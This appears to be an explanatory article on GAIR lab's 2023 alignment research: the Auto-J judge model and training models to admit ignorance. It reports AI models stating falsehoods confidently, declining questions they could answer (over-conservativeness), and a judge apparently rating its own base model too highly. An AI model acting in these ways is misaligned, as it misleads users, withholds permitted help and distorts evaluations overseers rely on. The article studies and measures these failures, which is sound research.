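# Honesty training and AI judges: the alignment research of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's GAIR lab

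## The laboratory and the problems it took up in 2023

The Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Pengfei Liu, an associate professor at the university, leads it. In late 2023 the group published two papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. The October paper presented Auto-J, a language model that judges the answers of other models. The December paper described a way to train models to say "I don't know" when they lack an answer. Both papers drew on the question of how to measure the quality of machine-written text, which Liu had worked on since before ChatGPT existed.

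### Pengfei Liu and GAIR

Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Pengfei Liu* page lists Liu's research directions as language model pre-training and the generation and evaluation of text. *Pengfei Liu 0003*, an entry in dblp, an index of computer science papers, lists Fudan University, also in Shanghai, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as earlier affiliations. GitHub's *pfliu nlp* profile, which predates Liu's move to Jiao Tong, describes the Carnegie Mellon post as a postdoctoral position in the Language Technologies Institute.

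Evaluation is a recurring subject in the publications of those years. In 2021 Liu and colleagues released ExplainaBoard, a leaderboard meant to explain how language systems perform as well as rank them. In the same year Yiran Chen, Liu and Xipeng Qiu of Fudan published *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, a test of the programs that look for factual errors in summaries. Researchers call this testing of evaluators meta-evaluation. In 2022 Weizhe Yuan, Liu and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon published a paper on whether a machine could write reviews of scientific papers, a task close to the written critiques that Auto-J would later produce. Yuan, Qiu and Neubig each co-authored at least one of the 2023 alignment papers.

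GAIR was active by August 2023, the date on a demonstration of its fact-checking tool, FacTool. GAIR hosts the demonstration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The lab says its mission is to build generative AI that is "intelligent, ethical, transparent, and accountable" and aligned with human values. It is distinct from the GAIR conference, which the Chinese technology site Leiphone runs.

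GAIR's researchers came from several institutions. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which presented Auto-J, has six authors, four of whom listed GAIR alongside a home institution. Junlong Li was at Jiao Tong, Shichao Sun at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Run-Ze Fan at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Liu listed both Jiao Tong and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. On the honesty paper, lead author Yuqing Yang listed Fudan and GAIR, and Ethan Chern listed Jiao Tong and GAIR. The lab seems to have worked as a second affiliation that let people join Liu's projects while staying at their own universities. In the notes to its code release, *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), GAIR also thanks the Shanghai AI Laboratory for computing resources.

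GAIR now describes itself as part of SII, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, "with joint effort from SJTU". Its research has also broadened since 2023. The titles in dblp for 2024 and 2025 include a series on replicating o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, along with work on reinforcement learning and on agents that use a computer. The team has continued to work on evaluation. In January 2026, SII's research news page, *科研创新*, carried a piece by Liu's team on how to assess AI agents. Two months later, SII announced an open-source model for audio and video that the team had built with the company Sand.ai.

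### The making of a chat model in 2023

In 2023, developers usually trained a chat model in three stages. The first, pre-training, used most of the computing power. The developer ran a neural network over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusted its parameters so that it gave a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The result, called a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

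The developer then trained the base model further on thousands of example requests paired with the desired outputs. After this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model answered questions and followed instructions. In the last stage, people compared two answers to the same request and marked the one they preferred. The developer trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusted the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher.

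Li and colleagues point out that this recipe leads to two kinds of evaluation. Training a reward model requires pairwise comparison, which means deciding which of two answers is better or whether they tie. Checking a finished system more often requires single-response evaluation, which means critiquing and rating one answer on its own.

The honesty paper puts the process in a compact notation. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, write M_t for the model at stage t and y = M_t(x) for its answer to the input x. A value function v(x, y) turns a human value into a number. For harmlessness, v is 1 if the answer is harmless and 0 otherwise, and the number comes either from human annotators or from a model that has learned their preferences. The next version of the model is then

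M_(t+1) = f(M_t, v),

where f stands for any training method, such as supervised fine-tuning. The step can repeat. Llama 2-Chat, the chat model that Meta released in mid-2023 and that both GAIR papers built on, was the last of five successive versions. The notation makes it plain that everything depends on v. A developer who cannot compute v for some value has nothing to train towards.

These values were usually summarized as "helpful, harmless, honest", from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A helpful model does what the user asks, and a harmless one refuses to assist with dangerous or abusive requests. Honesty is harder to define. Yang and colleagues describe a long-standing debate about what the word should mean for a machine, and observe that research had concentrated on the other two aims.

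The most visible failure of honesty was hallucination, in which a model states something false fluently and confidently. A user who asks where a minor politician was born may get the name of a real but wrong town, in the same tone as a correct answer. Pre-training already encourages this, because a plausible town name is a good guess at the next word. Fine-tuning can make it worse. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley that an example answer containing a fact the model never learned teaches it to assert things it does not know. Conversely, an example that declines a question the model could have answered teaches it to withhold knowledge. If Schulman is right, developers must find out what a particular model knows before they can write good training examples for honesty.

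### Earlier ways of scoring text

For most of the 2000s and 2010s, researchers scored machine-written text by comparing it with a reference, a text that a person had written for the same input. BLEU (2002), for translation, and ROUGE (2004), for summaries, count the words and short phrases that the two texts share. This works tolerably when good outputs resemble one another, but it gives good paraphrases low scores and requires a reference for every test item. Later measures compared neural network representations of the words' meanings, which helped with paraphrase but still required a reference.

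BARTScore, which Yuan, Neubig and Liu published in 2021, changed what the score measures. It takes BART, an existing language model that reads one text and generates another, and computes how probable BART finds the text under evaluation. If x is the starting text and y the text to score, with words y_1, y_2 and so on, then in its basic form

score = log p(y_1 | x) + log p(y_2 | y_1, x) + log p(y_3 | y_1, y_2, x) + …

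Suppose the three words of a summary have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The score is the natural logarithm of their product, 0.1, which is about −2.3. If the middle word is replaced by one that contradicts the source, and its probability falls to 0.01, the score drops to about −6.0. When x is the source document, the score indicates whether the summary follows from it, and no reference is needed. If a reference exists, x can be the reference instead.

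*GPTScore: Evaluate as You Desire*, by Jinlan Fu, See-Kiong Ng, Zhengbao Jiang and Liu, appeared in February 2023 and added instructions. The evaluator puts a sentence such as "write a fluent summary of the following text" before the source, then measures the probability a large language model assigns to the candidate summary after that opening. Replacing "fluent" with "factually accurate" changes the quality being measured without any new training.

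Scores of this kind are single numbers, so a developer learns that an answer did badly but not why. They also measure how probable a text is, not how good it is, and a model trained on the web can assign a higher probability to a widespread misconception than to its correction.

FacTool, released in July 2023 by I-Chun Chern and colleagues including Liu, addressed the second weakness for factual claims. A language model first splits the text into separate claims. For "Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity", one claim is that Einstein won the prize and another is that relativity was the reason. The system then writes a search query for each claim, collects evidence with an outside tool, and has the language model decide whether the evidence supports the claim. Here the first claim passes and the second fails, because the prize was for work that included the photoelectric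 effect. FacTool checks computer code by running it, and references to scientific papers by using a scholarly search engine. Liu also co-wrote FELM, an October 2023 benchmark for this kind of checking system. FacTool catches an error only after the model has made it, and a failed claim does not show whether the model had the right answer somewhere in its parameters.

LIMA, a May 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere, with Liu as a co-author, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and skipped preference training. The model did well against much more heavily trained systems. To explain this, LIMA proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it the form in which to present that knowledge. One strong result on one base model is weak evidence for such a broad claim.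 But it made small, well-chosen training sets seem like a credible approach, and a university lab could afford them. Both GAIR papers would rely on thousands of examples rather than millions.

### Judging without a reference

By 2023 the tasks had shifted from older exercises, such as labelling the parts of a sentence, to requests like brainstorming and email writing, according to Li and colleagues. These requests have no reference answer. Two good emails declining the same invitation may have almost no phrases in common, so a word-overlap score between them would be close to meaningless.

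Human judgement remained the best measure, but it was slow and expensive, so many researchers turned to a judge model, a language model that assesses the answers of other models. The user gives it the original request, one or two answers and an instruction, and it writes a verdict in ordinary language. LIMA's evaluation already used one. The same year, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues provided two sets of data for checking such judges against people. MT-Bench has 80 hand-written queries with expert preferences. The other set has more than 30,000 queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers.

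The verdicts of strong commercial models agreed fairly well with human ones, but Li and colleagues had practical complaints about relying on GPT-4, ChatGPT or Claude. Each call cost money, which adds up when a team wants to test every intermediate version of a model. The companies could change their models at any time, so another laboratory might not be able to reproduce a published score. Judges also showed position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

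Some groups had begun to train judges that anyone could download. PandaLM compared two answers and gave a short explanation, while Shepherd wrote critiques of a single answer. Each handled one form of evaluation. Li and colleagues objected that such models learned largely from synthetic data, online forums or older language datasets rather than from the range of requests people make to deployed chatbots. They also wanted longer explanations, so that a person could check the reasoning behind a verdict.

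### Admitting ignorance

Making models honest required more than a better judge. Chat models in 2023 seldom answered factual questions with "I don't know." A reader can usually tell whether an answer is harmful, and the same standard applies to every model. But whether an answer is honest depends on what the model has learned, which varies between models. The same question can therefore call for "I don't know" from a small model that has never encountered the fact and an answer from a larger one that has.

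Yang and colleagues give two reasons why the boundary of a model's knowledge is hard to find. Most developers do not disclose their pre-training data, so outsiders cannot look up what a model has seen. Even full disclosure would not be enough, because a model can fit its training text perfectly and still fail to produce a fact from it when asked. The GAIR group therefore gave up on identifying knowledge directly and instead tested whether the model could answer a given question correctly.

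The lab took its definition of honesty from the *Analects* of Confucius, in which wisdom is saying that you know when you know and that you don't when you don't. The first half matters as much as the second, because a model that declines every question is useless even though it never hallucinates.

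## October 2023: Auto-J, a model trained to judge other models' answers

Auto-J is a 13-billion-parameter language model that can compare two answers or evaluate a single one, and it writes a critique in either case. Li and colleagues made it by fine-tuning an existing chat model on about 4,400 judgments GPT-4 had written. They released the model and its data with the paper in October 2023, and ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in January 2024.

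### Building the training data

What makes an answer good depends on the request. A travel plan has to be feasible, for example, but song lyrics don't. Li and colleagues therefore sorted requests into 58 scenarios, such as planning, code generation and chitchat, including one for requests that fit nowhere else. They then wrote 332 criteria by hand. Some, such as accuracy and harmlessness, apply to many scenarios. Others apply to only one. In the planning scenario, for example, a good answer covers logistics and budget and uses headings and bullet points.

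The requests and answers for the pairwise data came from six public collections. Each entry holds a request, two machine-written answers and a label showing which answer a person preferred, or that the two tied. The group kept only the first turn of each English conversation. Chatbot Arena supplied about four-fifths of the pairs in the training set.

To sort the entries, the researchers trained a second 13-billion-parameter model to classify each request by scenario. They began with about ten requests per scenario, brainstormed with ChatGPT's help. They then ran the model on real requests, corrected up to 50 of its labels per scenario by hand, and trained it again. The final classifier labeled 72.6% of test requests correctly, so GPT-4 may have received the wrong scenario's criteria for many of the pairs.

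Li and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair. They instructed it to name only the criteria that separated the answers, add any other factors that mattered for the request, and finish with a decision. For exam questions and similar tasks, GPT-4 wrote its own answer first. The researchers discarded every judgment that contradicted the human label and kept at most 100 pairs per scenario. This left 3,436 pairs, with many scenarios at the limit but only one pair for code simplification.

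The filter kept only training pairs on which GPT-4 and a person gave the same verdict. It may also have removed most of the close calls. Only 7% of the training pairs are ties, compared with 27% in the later test. GPT-4 rarely declares ties, so it probably disagreed with many of the people who did.

For single-response evaluation, the group selected 960 answers from Chatbot Arena. When GPT-4 was given the criteria, its critiques followed them too closely. Li and colleagues therefore collected two critiques of each answer, one written with the criteria and one without, and had GPT-4 merge them and add a rating from 1 to 10. In one example, a user had asked for a five-day trip to France and the model's plan stopped after day four. Both critiques mentioned the missing day. The one written without the criteria also criticized the long journey from Paris to the Riviera, and the one written with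 them suggested including a budget. GPT-4 kept all of these points in the merged critique and rated the plan 5. Only 34 of the 960 ratings were above 6.5. Unlike the pairs, these answers had no human labels to check GPT-4's ratings against.

### Training

Li and colleagues built Auto-J by training Llama 2-Chat 13B for five passes over the data. They used eight A100 graphics processors, a modest amount of hardware.

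GPT-4 had seen the criteria when it wrote the judgments, but the researchers gave Auto-J only the request, the answer or answers, and a short instruction. In early experiments that included the criteria, Auto-J often just paraphrased them. Without them, it could reproduce GPT-4's judgments only by learning which considerations GPT-4 raised for each kind of request. This resembles context distillation, in which a model learns to behave as if it had instructions that it no longer receives. Omitting the criteria also makes Auto-J easier to use, since nobody has to classify a new request before judging the answers to it.

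To reduce position bias, the researchers included every pair in the training set twice. In the second copy, they swapped the order of the answers and changed the labels "Response 1" and "Response 2" in the judgment to match. The better answer therefore appears equally often in each position, so a model cannot lower its training error by favouring one position. The researchers also duplicated the single-response examples to keep the two tasks in balance.

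### Agreement with people

The main test had 1,392 pairs of answers, 24 for each scenario. Where the public collections had too few labelled pairs, the group generated new answers and labelled them by hand. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it was the same both times and matched the human label.

A judge that guessed at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would score about 11% on this test, because it would have to match the human label in both orders, with a 1/3 chance each time (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9). A judge that always declared a tie would score 27%.

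| Judge | Agreement with people | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement where the verdict was the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 85.9% | 73% |
| Auto-J | 55.0% | 83.4% | 66% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 46.1% | 69.9% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 42.7% | 62.4% | 68% |
| Claude 2 | 42.6% | 63.4% | 67% |
| PandaLM | 38.9% | 66.8% | 58% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 29.8% | 48.6% | 61% |

The training raised the base model's agreement by 25 percentage points, from barely above the always-tie score to second place. The last column, which divides the first by the second, suggests that much of the gain came from greater consistency. When ChatGPT gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with people about as often as Auto-J did, but it contradicted itself far more. The comparison somewhat favors the weaker judges, because the pairs on which they stayed consistent were probably easier. Even so, much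 of Auto-J's lead over ChatGPT seems to come from its consistency.

Results also varied by type of request. Auto-J outscored GPT-4 on general communication, 55.2% to 52.4%, but trailed it on code, 47.5% to 68.3%. In Li and colleagues' table, ChatGPT outscored Auto-J on exam questions, 40.3% to 38.9%, although they write that Auto-J beat every judge except GPT-4 in every group of scenarios.

A correct verdict can also rest on a false reason. In one of the paper's showcase examples, a user wants an email telling family about flights booked for Thanksgiving. Auto-J picks the answer that people preferred, partly because it gives the arrival and departure dates, but both emails give them.

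Two ablations, experiments that change one part of a system to see what it contributes, tested the value of the written explanations. A version of Auto-J trained to output only the verdict agreed with people 55.0% of the time. The full model's figure is 54.8% in the paper's text but 55.0% in its table. Li and colleagues posted a second version in December 2023 to fix typos in that table, so the figure in the text may be an older one. With either figure, writing explanations neither helped nor hurt the verdicts.

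The other ablation used the same pairs to train an ordinary reward model, which outputs a single number for each answer. It reached 54.5%. Other groups' reward models also came close on the leaderboard that Li and colleagues keep with their code, where Moss-RM has 54.3% and Auto-J has 55.0%. The comparison somewhat favored the reward models, because the group searched for the best threshold for declaring a tie for each one. Auto-J was little better than a reward model at picking the better answer, so its advantage was that it also wrote a critique.

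### The critiques, and GPT-4 as grader

Li and colleagues tested the critiques by having Auto-J and several other models criticise 232 answers, four per scenario. GPT-4 and four graduate students then separately chose the better critique. The students gave Auto-J 117 wins, 72 ties and 43 losses against ChatGPT, and 107 wins, 41 ties and 84 losses against GPT-4.

The result against GPT-4 is surprising for a model trained on GPT-4's output, but the margin is small. Ignoring ties, two equally good critics would produce a split at least as uneven as 107 to 84 about one time in ten. Auto-J's wins also came mostly from everyday conversation and functional writing, while the students preferred GPT-4's critiques on code, exam questions and creative writing. The training method may explain part of the result, because Auto-J learned from critiques that GPT-4 had put together in three steps, whereas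 GPT-4 had to write its critiques for the comparison in a single step.

Another test used Auto-J's ratings to choose the best of several answers, a procedure called best-of-N selection. For each of 116 requests, two 7-billion-parameter chat models wrote 32 answers apiece, and GPT-4 graded the answer Auto-J rated highest. Auto-J's choices from all 32 averaged 8.34 out of 10 for one chat model and 7.97 for the other. The best competing judges in the main comparison reached 8.25 and 7.66. The reward model from the ablation did about as well as Auto-J, with 8.42 and 7.94. Auto-J's ratings of individual answers had a correlation of 0.57 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.39 for that reward model.

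Agreement was much higher for whole systems. AlpacaEval is a public leaderboard on which GPT-4 compares models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Li and colleagues ranked 53 open models by average Auto-J rating, and the rank correlation with GPT-4's order was 0.97. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes much of the noise in single ratings, and the models differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Auto-J ranked its own base model tenth, while GPT-4 ranked it seventeenth, which may be a sign of self-preference.

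These results are open to the objection of circularity, because GPT-4 wrote the training judgments and then graded the best-of-N test, the AlpacaEval ranking and one of the two sets of grades in the critique contest. If Auto-J had learned GPT-4's preferences, including the bad ones, it would score well on all of them. Li and colleagues reply that people labeled the pairwise test and also graded the critiques. This answers the objection for those two tests, but the student graders gave Auto-J only 117 wins over ChatGPT in the critique contest, compared with GPT-4's 171. The researchers suggest that Auto-J's tidy structure led GPT-4 to pay less attention to the content.

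The reply does not cover the 1-to-10 ratings. GPT-4 supplied the ratings used in training and was also the standard in every test of them. The evidence therefore shows only that Auto-J approximates GPT-4's ratings, not how well those ratings match human opinion.

### Use and rivals

Two months after the release, GAIR itself used Auto-J in its honesty paper to check that its trained models were still helpful. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), a GAIR paper on rewriting training answers in clearer formats, describes Auto-J as "the best critique model besides GPT-4", a ranking that comes from another of the lab's studies. In December 2023, the group also released a smaller bilingual version with 6 billion parameters. It reached 53.5% on the English pairs and 49.4% on their Chinese translations, and occasionally mixed English words into Chinese critiques.

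Other groups built competing judges. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2025) first appeared in the same month as Auto-J and also trained models on GPT-4's judgments. Its models were as large as 33 billion parameters, and it studied position bias and related faults more closely than Auto-J did.

In *Self-Judge*, Ye and Ng (2024) set out to remove the dependence on GPT-4. Their method has a chat model rate its own answers while it can see a good reference answer. It then adjusts each rating by how similar the two texts are in meaning, and uses the results to train a judge that needs no reference. Ye and Ng report that this judge outperformed judges trained on GPT-4's scores, but they measured performance by correlation with GPT-4, so their evaluation still depended on GPT-4 even though the training did not.

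Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Praetor*, argued that Auto-J should let users supply their own criteria and that one list per scenario is too coarse, since two requests for a plan may need different criteria. They generated criteria for each request and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 947,000 evaluation examples. They also adopted Auto-J's answer swapping, left the criteria out of some training inputs as Li and colleagues had done, and used the Auto-J pairs as one of their tests.

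On FLASK, a set of answers to rate against given criteria, Praetor's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.69 and Auto-J's at 0.49. Leng and colleagues built Praetor from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer general chat model that already closed most of that gap, reaching 0.66 with no training as a judge.

### Independent tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four trained judges on one another's data. Auto-J did well at comparing pairs of answers. It scored 53.6% on its own test, against 56.9% for a newer version of GPT-4, and it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test.

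Auto-J did much worse on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers in which only one follows the instruction. It chose correctly 70% of the time in the ordinary part of the benchmark. In the four adversarial parts, where the wrong answer is more fluent or otherwise looks better, it scored between 21% and 47%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Auto-J's training may have contributed, since some of the criteria reward layout and rich detail.

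Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier" that has lost the general ability to follow instructions. As evidence, they found that Auto-J detected factual errors no better when the prompt asked specifically about facts. But on a safety benchmark, a prompt about safety raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%. They also trained a much smaller classifier on each judge's data. It roughly matched the judges on every test except Auto-J's, where it scored only 31.7%. Huang and colleagues suspect that many of the texts in that test were too long for the smaller classifier. The term "task-specific classifier" therefore fits Auto-J less well than the other three judges, though this doesn't change the LLMBar result.

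The same paper proposes having a trained judge evaluate every case, then having GPT-4 re-examine the half on which the judge's output probabilities show the least confidence. With Auto-J as the first judge, this raised average accuracy over four tests from 69.1% to 77.2%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, with half as many GPT-4 calls as using GPT-4 for every case.

Auto-J also did poorly on harder questions. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected 350 pairs of answers to difficult problems in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong, so a judge can't rely much on differences in style. Auto-J scored 36.6%, and its verdicts were inconsistent on 44% of pairs when the answers were swapped, compared with 17% on its own test. Tan and colleagues describe scores like this as worse than random guessing, which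 they put at 50%, but that baseline assumes the guesser picks the same answer in both orders. Guessing independently in each order would score 25%, which is lower than Auto-J's score.

JudgeLM's largest version did no better, at 35.7%. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9%. Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the problems. These problems were far too hard for Llama 2, so a judge built on it was very unlikely to recognise correct solutions.

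### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Most evaluators now prompt a general model instead of training a judge. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, compared three candidate judges with human experts and chose Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Cheaper models are also common. *UDHRBench* (2026), on human rights, uses four of them, including GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning.

Researchers have also become more careful about relying on one judge. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) checks Claude Haiku 4.5's scores against those of a judge from another company. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) takes the median of four judges and excludes each model's verdicts on itself. Self-preference was a small problem there, since including those verdicts would have changed the classification of only 6 of 318 runs.

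Small trained judges are still useful, but for a narrower range of tasks than Li and colleagues had in mind. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that many general models with 32 billion or more parameters matched human judgments well, and advises using specialised judges only for the tasks they were trained on. Within those limits, training can still improve a small model's judgments. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% when it was only prompted, while a reward model built on it scored 62.3%, higher than GPT-4o.

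Cost is a weaker reason to use a trained judge than it was in 2023, because companies now sell small general models cheaply. Reproducibility is still a good reason, since anyone who keeps a copy of Auto-J can rerun an old evaluation with exactly the same judge.

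## December 2023: training models to say "I don't know"

Yang and colleagues turned the saying from the *Analects* into a rule that a program could apply: an honest model answers a question if it knows the answer and declines if it doesn't. NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2024.

In their notation for alignment, honesty needs its own value function v(x, y), for a question x and an answer y. They set k(x) to 1 if the model knows the answer and −1 if it does not. They set c(x, y) to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an "I don't know" response. Then

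v(x, y) = 1 if k(x) × c(x, y) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

A correct answer to a known question scores 1, and so does declining to answer an unknown one, because −1 times −1 is 1. Everything else scores 0, including a lucky guess at an unknown question, which is correct but not honest by this definition.

### Honesty, truthfulness and knowledge

The paper's glossary distinguishes honesty from truthfulness, calibration and lying. A statement is truthful if it matches the facts. If a model has learned from bad web pages that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" is untruthful but honest, because it reports what the model has learned. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, but it doesn't have to decline any questions. A model lies if, to achieve some goal, it gives an answer that differs from what it has learned.

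Nobody can observe k(x) directly, so the researchers set it by whether the model could answer the question correctly. In the Sydney example, the model always gets the question wrong, so the method classes the question as unknown and trains the model to decline it. In practice, the method therefore treats honesty as closer to truthfulness than the definition does.

### Scoring a change in behavior

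The scores compare a model with its earlier version. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong before honesty training.

| Before training | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Declined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 right | 600 | 30 | 70 |
| 300 wrong | 20 | 100 | 180 |

The prudence score is the share of questions the model declines among those it fails to answer correctly both before and after training. The 20 it now gets right drop out, leaving 280, and it declines 180 of these, or 64.3%. The over-conservativeness score is the share of the original 700 that it now declines, 70/700 or 10%. The honesty score averages prudence with one minus over-conservativeness: (64.3% + 90%) / 2 = 77.1%.

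A model that declines every question scores 100% on both prudence and over-conservativeness, and one that never declines scores 0% on both. In either case, the honesty score is 50%. Declining at random does no better, because it raises both scores equally. Only a model that can tell the two kinds of question apart can score above 50%.

The honesty score hardly changes when a model gets questions wrong that it used to get right. If 130 questions had gone from right to wrong instead of 30, with 500 still right, the score would still be 77.1%, even though the model would have forgotten far more. Yang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy, which falls from 70% to 62% in the example.

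### Prompting and three ways to train

The simplest method needs no training. The researchers added an instruction to the question, telling the model it could say it was unable to answer.

For training, the researchers took about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and had the model answer each one ten times with some randomness. The share of correct answers is the question's expected accuracy. They set the threshold for knowledge at 0.1, so the model counted as knowing an answer if it was right once in ten tries. This is a lenient standard, since a model that is right one time in ten will usually be wrong when a user asks once. A higher threshold would label more questions unknown and teach the model to decline more often.

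The training methods differ in what they do with this number. Take a question that the model answered correctly three times out of ten:

- **Absolute** treats the question as known and trains the model on one of its own correct answers. Had all ten samples been wrong, the target would have been a fixed apology for not being able to answer.
- **Confidence** also uses a correct answer but puts a statement of confidence in front of it. The numerical version gives a figure, here 30%, and the verbal version uses a phrase for being rather unsure.
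- **Multisample** makes ten training examples from the question, three with correct answers and seven with the apology. The model therefore learns to decline a question more often the less reliably it can answer it.

### Results on trivia questions

The main tests used Llama 2-Chat 13B, the model on which the lab had also built Auto-J. On TriviaQA questions that were not in the training set, Yang and colleagues report these percentages:

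| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 73.71 |
| Trained on gold answers | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 71.47 |
| Prompting | 33.77 | 12.50 | 60.64 | 64.70 |
| Absolute | 47.70 | 9.94 | 68.88 | 71.30 |
| Confidence, numerical | 61.11 | 12.38 | 74.37 | 69.80 |
| Confidence, verbal | 58.91 | 10.68 | 74.12 | 73.34 |
| Multisample | 67.72 | 15.89 | 75.91 | 68.88 |

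The verbal Confidence method (Confidence-Verb in the paper) beat prompting on every measure. Multisample had the highest honesty score, but it declined more of the questions the model used to get right and lost about five points of accuracy. Absolute and the Confidence methods used the same questions and threshold, so the gap of more than five points in honesty between them comes from the statements of confidence. Apparently a model learns the limits of its knowledge more easily from graded labels than from yes-or-no labels.

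None of the methods came close to solving the problem. After verbal confidence training, the model still gave wrong answers to about two in five of the questions it could not answer. Many of those answers presumably included a warning that the model was unsure, but hedging does not raise the honesty score.

### Beyond the training questions

Yang and colleagues then tested the trained models on other kinds of questions. On a set of unambiguous questions that people had typed into Google, honesty was 57.39% for prompting, 68.74% for verbal Confidence and 70.18% for Multisample. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but the gains were smaller. Multisample now declined to answer almost a quarter of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

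They also wrote 1,000 questions asking who had written particular scientific papers from 2023. Llama 2's pre-training data ended before those papers appeared, so the model should always have declined to answer. It declined 28.9% of the questions with prompting alone, 34.2% after Absolute training, 79.9% after verbal Confidence training and 86.2% after Multisample training. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the training taught more than a list of trivia to avoid. It is also a favourable case, because every question has the same form and a model could learn to treat the authorship of unfamiliar papers as a warning sign.

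The trained models were also tested for the opposite failing, which is declining questions they could answer. The test used 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered correctly. The model trained with Verbal Confidence declined 3.6% of them, and the one trained with Multisample declined 9.4%.

Ordinary fine-tuning also made the model worse at the easy questions. For comparison, the researchers had trained a model on the same trivia questions as Absolute, but with the correct reference answers, called gold answers, wherever Absolute's training data had an apology. Its accuracy on the easy questions fell from 100% to 87.7%, while Absolute's fell to 95.9%. The two training sets differed only in how they treated questions the model couldn't answer, so this is good support for John Schulman's argument that teaching a model facts it never learned encourages it to make things up.

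The training almost completely failed on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, verbal Confidence had an honesty score of 50.79%, barely above the score for never declining to answer. Adding a small number of MMLU questions to the training data raised it only to 54.67%. The threshold may be part of the reason, because a model guessing at random among four options would answer a question correctly at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time. A one-in-ten rule would therefore label nearly every question known.

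Honesty training had little effect on the quality of answers to everyday requests. Auto-J and GPT-4 each rated answers from before and after training, and the trained models scored within about a tenth of a point of the original on a ten-point scale. The paper gives Auto-J's rating of the original model as 5.56 in the main text and 5.26 in the appendix. One of these is presumably a misprint, but the loss is small with either figure.

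### Objections

The method's weakest point in theory is that it uses correctness as a proxy for knowledge. A model may give a wrong answer because it holds a false belief, or it may fail to produce a fact it holds internally. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the simplification but argue that on general-knowledge questions, a wrong answer is more likely to be invented than sincerely learned. This is reasonable for trivia but not for questions built around popular misconceptions, which are difficult precisely because models have learned the errors. They also set lying aside, because models at the time seldom withheld a correct answer unless someone had prompted or trained them to. GAIR later addressed lying in its 2024 benchmark BeHonest.

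Research on models' internal workings strengthens the objection. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which a small classifier used a model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones with 71% to 83% accuracy. In other work it covers, models gave wrong answers even when such a classifier could identify the right one. Sampling ten answers may therefore underestimate what a model knows, and the training may teach it to decline questions whose answers a better method could have drawn out.

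The researchers identified "I don't know" responses by searching for key phrases, such as an apology. This suits models that have learned one fixed sentence for declining, but it can mislabel other responses. On the easy questions, Multisample was counted as declining 9.4% and answering 96.2% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. More than half of its supposed refusals must therefore have also contained the right answer, but the over-conservativeness score still counts them as refusals.

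Later researchers often use a language model for this task. The instructions in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) and *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) also count strong uncertainty and objections to the question as abstentions. For example, the right reply to a question about a leopard's wings is that leopards have none, which a search for apologies would miss. The broader definition would also count many of the hedged answers from the Confidence methods as abstentions, so scores from the two approaches are not comparable.

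Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), another group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested whether this kind of fine-tuning carries over to new tasks. Their paper, *Rejection Improves Reliability*, cites "Alignment for Honesty" as an example of the approach, but they tested their own model, a Llama 2-Chat 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 arithmetic questions. The training target for each question was a correct answer if any of the model's samples was right and a refusal if none was, which is close to GAIR's Absolute method.

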